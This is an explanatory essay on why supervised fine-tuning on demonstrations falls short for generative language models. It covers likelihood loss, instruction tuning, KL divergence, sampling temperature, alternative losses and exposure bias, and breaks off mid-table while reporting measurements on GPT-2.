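# Why supervised fine-tuning fell short for generative language models, and the case for training on human preferences

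## How language models were trained before human feedback

A language model is a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. Many can also write by choosing likely words one after another. Until about 2020, developers usually built a model for a task in two steps. They trained it first on a very large body of general text, then on examples of correct output for the task. This worked well for sorting texts into categories and for short factual answers, but less well for stories, advice and conversation. For those uses, developers added a third step, in which they train the model further using people's judgments of its output. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, report that developers still usually apply the supervised step first and then reinforcement learning (training by reward, the usual form of the third step).

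### Tokens and the likelihood objective

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, parts of rarer words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of tokens. Given some text, a generative model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

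Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the text in the training data becomes more probable. This goal is the likelihood objective. Take a prompt x and a target answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all earlier tokens in view. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign makes a lower number better. The result is the loss, which training tries to reduce:

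loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, give the example of a model that must translate "That is good" into German. Treat the target "Das ist gut" as three tokens, and suppose the model gives them these (invented) probabilities:

| Target token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
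|---|---|---|
| Das | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| ist | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| gut | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Whole answer | 0.36 | 1.02 |

If a training step raises the probability of "Das" from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss falls from 1.02 to 0.55. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. At each position, the training program supplies the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones, a method called teacher forcing.

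Pretraining applies this objective, or a close variant of it, to unlabelled text. Labels aren't needed because each word in the text serves as the target for the words before it. This makes training material easy to collect in large amounts. Raffel and colleagues, for example, filtered one month's crawl of the web down to about 750 gigabytes of English text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

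### Pretraining plus labelled examples

Supervised transfer learning fine-tunes a pretrained model on labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with its correct output. This can work with few labels because the model has already learned a lot about language.

Google's BERT model made this method well known. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a mask symbol, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source. For a classification task, they added a single output layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the input into a score for each label, and trained the whole network on the labelled examples. Each task had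 its own fine-tuned copy, which took at most an hour to train on one of Google's machine-learning processors. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as spotting paraphrases and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, BERT scored 80.5, 7.7 points above the previous best. It also improved results on tasks with little data. On one with 2,500 training examples, the larger BERT model scored 70.1, compared with 56.0 for OpenAI's first GPT model.

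BERT's design suits labelling text and picking answers out of a passage, but not writing. T5, by Raffel and colleagues, handled both kinds of task by treating each one as producing output text from input text, with a short prefix to name the task. For translation, the input begins "translate English to German:" and the target is the German sentence. For a task on logical implication, the input contains the premise "I hate pigeons" and the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity", and the target is the single word "entailment". All of these tasks use the same likelihood loss. The largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder collection of tasks than GLUE. The previous best score on SuperGLUE was 84.6, and the human score was 89.8.

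The pigeon example shows why the method suited such tasks. Only one of the three labels is right, so the loss depends only on the probability the model gives that label. Raising that probability lowers the probability of wrong answers. Lower loss is therefore closely tied to more correct answers, and a computer can grade the answers by checking whether they match the right label.

For longer outputs, automatic scores were no longer a reliable measure of quality. T5 set a record on a benchmark of news summaries, as measured by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Raffel and colleagues warned that a higher ROUGE score need not mean a more coherent summary, and they cited an argument that models trained to maximize likelihood tend to repeat themselves. They still judged T5's own summaries coherent and largely correct, so supervised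 transfer learning had not failed on longer text.

### What a base model does with a question

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, changed how people used language models by letting them give it tasks in a prompt, without fine-tuning. It had 175 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next token of internet text. Plain requests got mixed results. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. It responded to a question about the purpose of a list in a piece of code with four multiple-choice options, then stopped. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

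Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave reporters another example. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, could respond with similar requests about climate change or the big bang. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses at a pattern as though the prompt were text on a web page. On the web, a request for a frog story may well appear in a list of writing exercises, and a question about code may come from an exam. Training rewarded the base model for predicting what comes next, and in these cases another exercise or a row of answer options is a good prediction.

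The failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports the same behaviour in a Google base model of 137 billion parameters. When asked for a French translation of "The dog runs", the model continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Yet with five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 34.7 on French to English by BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 7.2 with no examples. Five sentence pairs are too few to teach a model French, so it could already translate, and the examples indicated what kind of text to continue.

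### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, makes such coaxing less necessary. In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe distinguishes SFT from supervised transfer learning in general, using the term for training a generative model to imitate whole responses, called demonstrations, token by token. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results with ordinary supervised learning. The prompts came partly from OpenAI's customers and partly from the contractors.

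The contractors preferred this SFT model's output to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen worked examples. Fine-tuning the largest model took little more than a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. So little training can add new abilities only to a limited extent, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the company's whole fine-tuning procedure, human feedback included, as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do.

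In one of the best-known before-and-after examples, Axios quotes an apt answer to the moon-landing prompt, about people who went to the Moon and took pictures of what they saw. The answer came from InstructGPT, the finished model, which had gone through both SFT and training on human judgments, so we cannot tell from this example which of the two was responsible for the improvement. The SFT model's lead over GPT-3 suggests that demonstrations alone account for a good part of it.

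Jiang and colleagues compare SFT to behaviour cloning, in which a machine copies an expert's actions without any signal of how good each action is. This limits SFT because its results depend heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

### Instruction tuning on academic tasks

Writing demonstrations by hand costs money, but researchers already had hundreds of labelled datasets. In instruction tuning, they rephrase each dataset as instructions with correct responses, then fine-tune one model on the whole mixture. The aim is for the model to follow instructions for kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on.

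Wei and colleagues built FLAN by fine-tuning a language model on 62 datasets, which they sorted into 12 clusters by type of task. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test the model on one type of task, such as translation, they left every dataset of that type out of the fine-tuning. With the best wording for each dataset, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. After instruction tuning on other tasks, FLAN scored 35.9 on French-to-English translation without worked examples, slightly more than its base model scored with five.

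The gain could have come from practice on many tasks, so Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a version on inputs and outputs without the instructions. It averaged 37.3 over four held-out types of task, against 55.2 for FLAN, so the instructions themselves mattered a great deal. But models of 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at unseen tasks after instruction tuning. And on seven tasks that already took the form of finishing a sentence or passage, FLAN beat its base model on only three, as one would expect if the tuning mainly teaches a model to recognize an instruction as something to carry out.

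*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar result with a smaller model, T0. The team, a large academic and industrial collaboration, started from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 and gathered prompts from 36 contributors, whom they encouraged to vary their style. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of its size. The threshold that Wei and colleagues found therefore probably does not depend on size alone, but the two projects are hard to compare directly because they differ in architecture, pretraining data and mixture of tasks.

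Both projects used only supervised learning on correct answers, with no human judgments of the models' output. Supervised learning therefore made language models follow instructions before human feedback did.

### Closed tasks and open-ended generation

A closed task, such as deciding whether "I hate pigeons" implies animosity towards pigeons, has one correct answer or a small set of them. Open-ended generation covers tasks with many acceptable outputs that differ in quality. In the Stanford lecture course *Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning*, Yang gives the example of a request for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper. No answer key could list all the good stories, and some that fit the request may read much better than others. Summaries and translations fall in between, because many versions are acceptable but the source text rules out most others.

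Academic collections of fine-tuning tasks, such as FLAN and T0, lean towards tasks with fixed answers, because researchers prefer tasks that a computer can mark. But contractors who sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers classed about 57 per cent as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18 per cent as classification or question answering. Ouyang and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason why their contractors preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0.

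The obvious way to fix such a mismatch within supervised learning is to collect demonstrations of the tasks that users actually bring. OpenAI did this and then also used preference training, in which people compare responses to the same prompt, typically model-written ones, and mark which is better. Developers then train the model to produce more of what people preferred, often using a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the human choices.

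This extra stage takes more labour and computation, and 13,000 prompts is a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of examples in some academic datasets. Why would it not have been enough for OpenAI to spend the same effort on more demonstrations or better writers?

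## What the likelihood objective rewards and what it overlooks

More demonstrations would not be enough if the training objective itself were at fault. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI argued that it was in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two years before InstructGPT. Fine-tuning raises the likelihood of text that people wrote, whereas developers want text that people judge to be good. They argued that these goals differ because the likelihood objective treats important and trivial errors alike and rewards the model for giving probability to every demonstration, including poor ones. Separately, they noted that the text a model generates from differs from the text it trains on.

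### Errors of unequal importance

Suppose a demonstration summary contains the words "My boss fired me", and the model gives "fired" a probability of 0.5. The loss for that token is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the other half of the probability is on "sacked", the summary will be true whichever word the model samples. If it is on "promoted", half of the sampled summaries will be false. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the word in the demonstration.

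The resulting correction is the same size too. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Li, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* how one training step changes the logits. The step pushes the demonstrated token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. "Sacked" and "promoted" would each get a downward push of 0.5. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) formalizes the target, which in effect gives probability 1 to the observed token and 0 to all others, so a synonym counts as wrong.

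The upward push is largest for the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. It is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, but only 0.1 for one with probability 0.9. Li, He and colleagues point out that an unlikely token may contain something the model needs to learn, or it may be one writer's odd choice where the model had a good alternative. SFT pushes equally hard in both cases.

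Over many demonstrations, the loss begins to distinguish synonyms from factual errors. Some writers choose "sacked", and hardly any write "promoted" about a person who lost a job, so the model learns that only the synonym is common. But the loss can still penalise a factual error and a harmless difference in word frequency about equally. Suppose writers use "fired" and "sacked" equally often. One model matches that balance but writes "promoted" 5 per cent of the time. Another always gets the fact right but writes "fired" 66 per cent of the time and "sacked" 34 per cent. Both have an average loss about 0.05 above the minimum, though any reader would prefer the model that never reverses the fact. With unlimited data and capacity a model would make neither error, so this weakness matters to the extent that real models fall short of a perfect fit.

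### Good and sloppy demonstrations

Poor demonstrations cause trouble even for a model that fits its data perfectly. Suppose that 70 per cent of the demonstrations are good and 30 per cent are sloppy, and that nothing in the prompt indicates which kind will follow. If the model writes sloppily with probability q, the average loss from this choice is:

loss = −0.7 ln(1 − q) − 0.3 ln q

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model writes sloppily 30 per cent of the time (q = 0.3). A model that was sloppy only 1 per cent of the time would be more useful, but its loss would be 1.39. More demonstrations with the same mixture would not change the best-fitting rate, but demonstrations from better writers would.

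Real datasets contain such mixtures. Stiennon and colleagues worked with Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had added. They found that summaries of fewer than 16 tokens were usually poor, and they kept only those of 24 to 48 tokens. Their reward model later rated the discarded summaries as about 1.6 times less likely to win a comparison, on average. Developers can filter data this way and still use only supervised learning, but they need some judgment of quality to decide what to remove.

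### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The tendency to cover every demonstration follows from the way the likelihood objective measures distance. Let P(x) be the share of demonstrations that consist of text x, and Q(x) the probability that the model writes it. KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it comes in two directions:

forward KL: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

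reverse KL: D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)]

Both are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. Forward KL equals the average likelihood loss minus a constant that depends only on the data, so training that lowers one lowers the other. It weights each text by how often it occurs in the demonstrations. If a text occurs there and the model gives it no probability at all, the penalty is infinite, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this forces the model to spread probability over everything in the data. Reverse KL weights each text by how often the model writes it, so the penalty for leaving a style out is finite. In the 70/30 example the two measures give:

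| How often the model writes sloppily | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Never | Infinite | 0.36 |
| Always | Infinite | 1.20 |

A model that can produce only one style minimizes reverse KL by picking the more common one. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that in general, the reverse KL from settling on one of several separate clusters is minus the logarithm of that cluster's share, which here is −ln 0.7, or 0.36.

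The direction of the KL divergence matters mainly when the model cannot match its target. The top row of the table shows that a flexible model would write sloppily 30 per cent of the time under either measure. People often use the contrast between the two directions to explain why reinforcement learning gives better text than SFT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, describes SFT as minimizing forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimizing reverse KL. The larger change, however, is in the target. Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy on the reward model's score minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the SFT model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's SFT probability by e raised to the power of score/β,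 then rescales. If good responses score 1, sloppy ones score 0 and β is 0.5, the human judgments behind the scores shift the mixture from 70/30 to about 95/5.

### Likely text and good text

Likelihood is not a reliable measure of quality, because the most likely text is often not the best. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, credit Holtzman and colleagues with showing this in 2019. Under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, language models tend to repeat words, phrases and whole sentences. Newer models still did this in 2024. Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, continued an article about a cricketer by repeating the same sentence about his 41 matches over and over.

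Researchers still disagree about why models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes one camp that blames repetition in the training text and another that blames copying mechanisms inside the trained network. Dull responses are easier to explain, because a stock phrase can be the most likely response even when most writers give better ones. Suppose that 70 per cent of writers give good answers, spread evenly over a thousand versions, while the other 30 per cent all give the same stock phrase. Each good version then has a probability of 0.07 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the stock phrase.

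This counts against picking the likeliest text at least as much as against likelihood training, which only trains a model to match how often people write each thing. Developers have reduced the problem by changing how programs pick tokens. In nucleus sampling, for instance, the program draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90 per cent. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) lists half a dozen other such rules and penalties for repeated words, and none of them requires human comparisons.

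The training of InstructGPT gives better evidence that likelihood and quality can move in opposite directions. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes over the demonstrations. After the first epoch, the models were overfitting, and their loss on held-out demonstrations was getting worse. Yet further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. They then used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the SFT model to keep, so even their supervised baseline depended partly on human comparisons.

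Carlsson and colleagues took this to an extreme they call hyperfitting. They trained language models for 20 epochs on just 2,000 short passages, until the training loss was close to zero. The perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on unseen text rose from 36 to 389. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Yet raters judged the 256-token texts it produced with greedy decoding at least as good as the human original 42.9 per cent of the time, up from 25.6 per cent before hyperfitting. Much of this gain came from avoiding repetitive loops, since the original model reached 38.5 per cent with nucleus sampling and no extra training.

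Hyperfitted models put almost all of the probability on one token at each step, so any unseen text that continues differently scores very badly, however well the model writes. Loss on unseen text is therefore a poor guide to writing quality. Extra confidence does not fully explain why the writing improves, though. When Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a 1.1-billion-parameter model in *Beyond Temperature*, hyperfitting changed the top-ranked token at 43 per cent of steps. The improvement still came from likelihood training on human text, without any human judgments of the model's output.

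### Why overlap scores have the same fault

ROUGE compares each output with a reference text, so it cannot weigh errors by their seriousness either. If the reference has "fired", "sacked" lowers a summary's score as much as "promoted". Stiennon and colleagues checked how often ROUGE favoured the same summary as their labelers, the contractors who compared summaries for them. The two agreed about 57 per cent of the time when both summaries came from supervised models, but only about 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing, when both came from a model trained on human feedback. Picking the summary to which a supervised model gave the higher probability did no better on these pairs, and a larger supervised model did not reliably help.

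The reward model matched the labelers' preferences on 62 per cent of the same pairs. It had the advantage of being trained on judgments from the same pool of labelers, but 62 per cent is fairly high when labelers agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also tried optimizing for ROUGE by generating many summaries of each post and keeping the highest-scoring one. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they chose summaries by the reward model's score.

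### Can sampling fix the problem?

A developer can favour the majority style without further training by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program prefers likely tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. If one token decides between good and sloppy writing, a temperature of 0.5 turns the 70/30 mixture into 84/16, and 0.25 turns it into 97/3. This is a serious objection to the 70/30 argument, because hardly anyone has to use a model at temperature 1.

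Stiennon and colleagues found that very low sampling temperatures worked best for summaries and used a temperature of zero for every model in their final evaluations. Even with this help, their supervised models lost to the models trained on human feedback. A low temperature also favours common kinds of writing, which helps only when those kinds are good.

Temperature is also limited because it works on one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that this differs from favouring likely responses as a whole. Suppose one opening word leads to a single response with probability 0.44, and another leads to two responses with probability 0.28 each. Squaring the probabilities of the opening words favours the second word, because 0.56² is more than 0.44². Squaring the probabilities of whole responses favours the first word, because 0.44² is more than 0.28² + 0.28².

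Karan and Du built a sampler for whole responses. It repeatedly rewrites part of a response and tends to keep the version with the higher overall probability under the base model. On school competition maths it nearly matched a model trained with reinforcement learning, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a collection of general requests, it did better. But that model was trained on maths, so the AlpacaEval result doesn't show how the sampler would compare with a model trained on human preferences.

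Later tests of sharpening have been less favourable. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly, and the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 harder competition problems and found that sharpening did no better than greedy decoding. They also let the base model write each solution, but substituted the top token from a version trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This changed only about 4 per cent of tokens yet recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. In maths, then, much of the benefit came from choosing different tokens at a few points, which sharpening the base model's distribution did not achieve. An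 automatic checker graded the answers, so the same may not hold for essays or advice.

### Three more objections

If the problem is that the loss treats "promoted" like "sacked", annotators could mark the bad word and developers could lower its probability directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Li, He and colleagues mention a similar 2026 method called Forgetting, which trains a model away from tokens judged harmful. This should work well for wrong names, dates and facts, but it is harder to apply to a summary that leaves out the main point, because no word in it is wrong. Omissions seem to matter in practice, since Stiennon and colleagues' feedback-trained models improved on supervised models most in coverage, meaning how much of the important information they included. Marking words would avoid the extra work of reinforcement learning, but it still relies on human judgments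 of quality and so accepts that demonstrations alone leave something out.

Poor data harms preference training as well, but mistakes in comparisons do less damage than sloppy demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues had to train their labelers, monitor them and dismiss the weakest, yet the labelers agreed with the researchers on only about 73 per cent of the training comparisons. A careless choice between two summaries is partly random, however, and random errors tend to cancel out. When three labelers voted on a comparison, their agreement with researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. The reward model also became more accurate when its training data included labels that the labelers were unsure about. By contrast, a model trained on a sloppy demonstration learns to reproduce it. Comparisons lose this advantage if labelers share a bias, because more votes would then only confirm it.

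The broadest objection to the mismatch argument is that GPT-3 wrote strikingly good text after likelihood training alone, which would be odd if the objective were badly wrong. This rules out a strong version of the argument, in which good writing requires reinforcement learning. A model that imitates human text closely will write about as well as the people it imitates, including their lapses, and for many purposes that is good. GPT-3's success is still compatible with a weaker version of the argument, in which developers can do better by aiming at quality directly, though by an unspecified amount.

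### Changing the loss and keeping the demonstrations

If the logarithm in the loss causes the trouble, developers could replace it and keep the same demonstrations. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tests several replacements, the simplest of which uses −p instead of −ln p for each token. This changes the upward push on the demonstrated token from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For a token with probability 0.01, the push falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, while for a token with probability 0.9, it falls only from 0.10 to 0.09. The model therefore learns very little from tokens to which it assigns very low probability.

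This also changes the answer to the 70/30 example. The average loss becomes −0.7(1 − q) − 0.3q, which simplifies to −0.7 + 0.4q and is lowest when q is zero. The best-fitting model now always writes in the majority style, and would do so even if most of the demonstrations were sloppy, because the loss includes no judgment of quality.

The results depended heavily on how much the model knew beforehand:

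| Task | Model | Score with −ln p | Score with −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of five tests | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Medicine, average of ten tests | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles with letters drawn in keyboard characters | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the models gave the words in the demonstrations an average probability of about 0.8 in maths, a little over 0.5 in medicine and close to zero in the puzzles. In maths, the unlikely words seem to have been mostly noise. When Li, Qiu and colleagues kept the logarithm but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, the maths score was 32.0, nearly the same as with −p. In the puzzles, the model had to learn the unlikely words, so it learned nothing from a loss that gives them less weight.

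The maths result means that the usual loss can waste much of what good demonstrations offer, so some of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT may come from a poor choice of loss. The evidence is weaker for open-ended requests. Li, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on about 140,000 instructions with responses and compared the two losses on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the responses. After a correction for length, the model trained with −p won 41.0 per cent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6 per cent at 7 billion and 57.5 per cent at 14 billion. They attribute the trend to stronger base models, although they also used lower learning rates for the larger ones. Even the best result is a modest lead over ordinary SFT, and the experiment did not include a model trained on human preferences.

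*PriFT* (2026) summarizes five variations on this idea by other researchers, which weight each token by the model's probability for it, the model's uncertainty at that point, or both. Li, He and colleagues note that such weights can weaken the push towards a demonstrated word but can't reverse it. Their method, SCALE, completes ordinary SFT and then learns where to strengthen, weaken or reverse its effects, to make the model's predictions more certain. It beat one of the weighting methods by 1.9 to 6.1 points on maths tests.

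All of these methods use the model's confidence to decide how much weight to give each part of a demonstration. That works when the confidence comes from accurate knowledge of the subject. When the model is confidently wrong, it assigns the correct word a low probability, and a loss such as −p gives that word little weight. Li, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they name confident invention of facts as a case where a model's probabilities are a poor measure of its knowledge.

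## Whether small errors build up as a model writes

A better loss would not remove the mismatch between training and generation that Stiennon and colleagues noted. During training, teacher forcing gives the model a correct prefix (the tokens before the one it has to predict), but when the model writes for a user, it continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes. Researchers call this exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to prefixes that somebody else wrote.

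Suppose a demonstration reads "My boss fired me, so I need a new job", and the model favours "promoted" as the third word. In training this raises the loss, but the program still puts "fired" into the prefix, so the model predicts the rest from the demonstration's own words. When the model writes on its own, "promoted" stays in the prefix, and the model may go on to describe a pay rise. Errors can build up if the prefix is unlike anything in the demonstrations, because the model was not trained to continue such text. It is then more likely to make a second mistake, which makes the prefix stranger still. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) describes an extreme case, in which the model cannot recover from an unlikely prefix and writes seemingly random symbols.

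Researchers still use this argument against SFT. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model that drifts away from its training data will inevitably hallucinate, because SFT in effect teaches it that all preceding steps are correct. The evidence supports a weaker claim and does not show that hallucination is inevitable.

### A simple sum and its assumptions

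If each token has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that 200 tokens in a row are all correct is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 tokens it is 0.7 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, trace this kind of calculation to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They say it assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the whole output.

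Neither assumption suits ordinary prose. A writer who gets a date wrong can correct it in the next sentence, and a model that writes "sacked" where the demonstration has "fired" has done no harm. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more careful version of the argument, which accepts any output close enough to the target. But this version still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

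The calculation also has little to do with exposure bias. A model given a correct prefix at every step would have the same 37 per cent chance of a faultless run if its error rate were the same. Exposure bias adds errors only if one error makes the next more likely.

Sinha and colleagues tested for this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They edited the chat history to make a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong. They marked each new total only on whether the model had added correctly to the previous one, so an old mistake did not count twice. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

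Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing the text in the most likely way, and after a long run of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. If so, lack of practice with strange prefixes is not the whole cause. A model that had learned human text perfectly might also keep writing wrong sums, just as GPT-3 followed a request for a story with more requests.

Models that reason at length before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, which may have steered them towards the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But these models also work out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning, and removing the history helped ordinary models too. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5 added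 up 2,176 numbers in a single turn and got the total right at least 80 per cent of the time. Under the simple calculation, that would take an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

### The quadratic bound

The best-known theoretical result on compounding errors comes from imitation learning, the field to which behaviour cloning belongs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let H be the number of steps, and let ε be the learner's average chance of a mistake per step in situations that the expert gets into. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then:

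extra cost compared with the expert ≤ H²ε

The chance of a mistake somewhere in H steps is at most Hε. After a mistake, the learner may be in a situation it has never seen and may get every remaining step wrong, making up to H mistakes. Multiplying the two gives a limit of H²ε on the expected number of mistakes. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the limit would be Hε. With ε at one in 10,000, the limit for a 200-token response is 0.02 mistakes without compounding and 4 with it. Doubling the length doubles the first limit and quadruples the second.

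Small errors do build up badly in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen and gives a formula for its expected number of mistakes. The formula fits a task in which each symbol is a 0 or a 1 that depends on the one before, so one slip inverts every later symbol until the next slip. A model with an error rate of 0.5 per cent on correct prefixes would average one mistake in 200 symbols if it were always given correct prefixes, but about 57 when it continues from its own output.

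The bound is pessimistic because it assumes nothing about how the learner behaves outside the situations in the demonstrations. Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that grows only in proportion to length, under two conditions. The learner must have a low error rate in the situations it creates itself, and an expert who took over after a mistake must be able to get back on course within a few steps. An expert driver could do this if the car were drifting towards the kerb, but not if it had gone over a cliff. Most errors in prose are more like drifting towards the kerb, since a writer can usually continue sensibly from a clumsy sentence.

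### Early remedies

To train the learner on situations it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then performs the task. The expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, the developer adds these examples to the training data, and the learner trains again. Each round of training is ordinary supervised learning. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

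For text, this would take an expert who could supply the right next word after any prefix, however odd. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) did without one in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their method builds each prefix from a random mixture of correct tokens and tokens the model has just sampled, and increases the model's share as training goes on. It improved results on several tasks and contributed to a winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition.

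Scheduled sampling gives the model practice with its own prefixes but doesn't always teach it a sensible way to continue them. The target is still the next token of the original demonstration, as the formulas in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) show. If the demonstration begins "Ann was fired" and the model has replaced "was" with "lost", scheduled sampling trains it to follow "Ann lost" with "fired".

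*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) avoids this with reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole output, an automatic metric scores it against the reference, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The paper's method, MIXER, combines this with ordinary likelihood training. Researchers were therefore using reinforcement learning against exposure bias, without human judgments of the output, five years before Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries.

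### Measuring the build-up in GPT-2

These remedies improved scores, but that did not prove that exposure bias had been the problem. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, tried to measure it directly. Measuring a model's error after a prefix that no person wrote requires the correct probabilities for the next token. They approximated these with a copy of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They then tested the original GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, by having it continue 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each.

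At each token, the error is the forward KL divergence from the stand-in to the tested model. Arora and colleagues first averaged this over prefixes from real articles, which gives the error to expect without exposure bias. They then added up the error over prefixes that the model had written itself. If the average error is 0.1 per token, for example, 500 tokens should add up to 50. A total of 80 would be an excess of 60 per cent. The excess depended heavily on how the program picked tokens:

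| Way of picking tokens | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the five likeliest partial texts | 70% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% |
| Nucleus sampling (94 per cent) | 49% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% |

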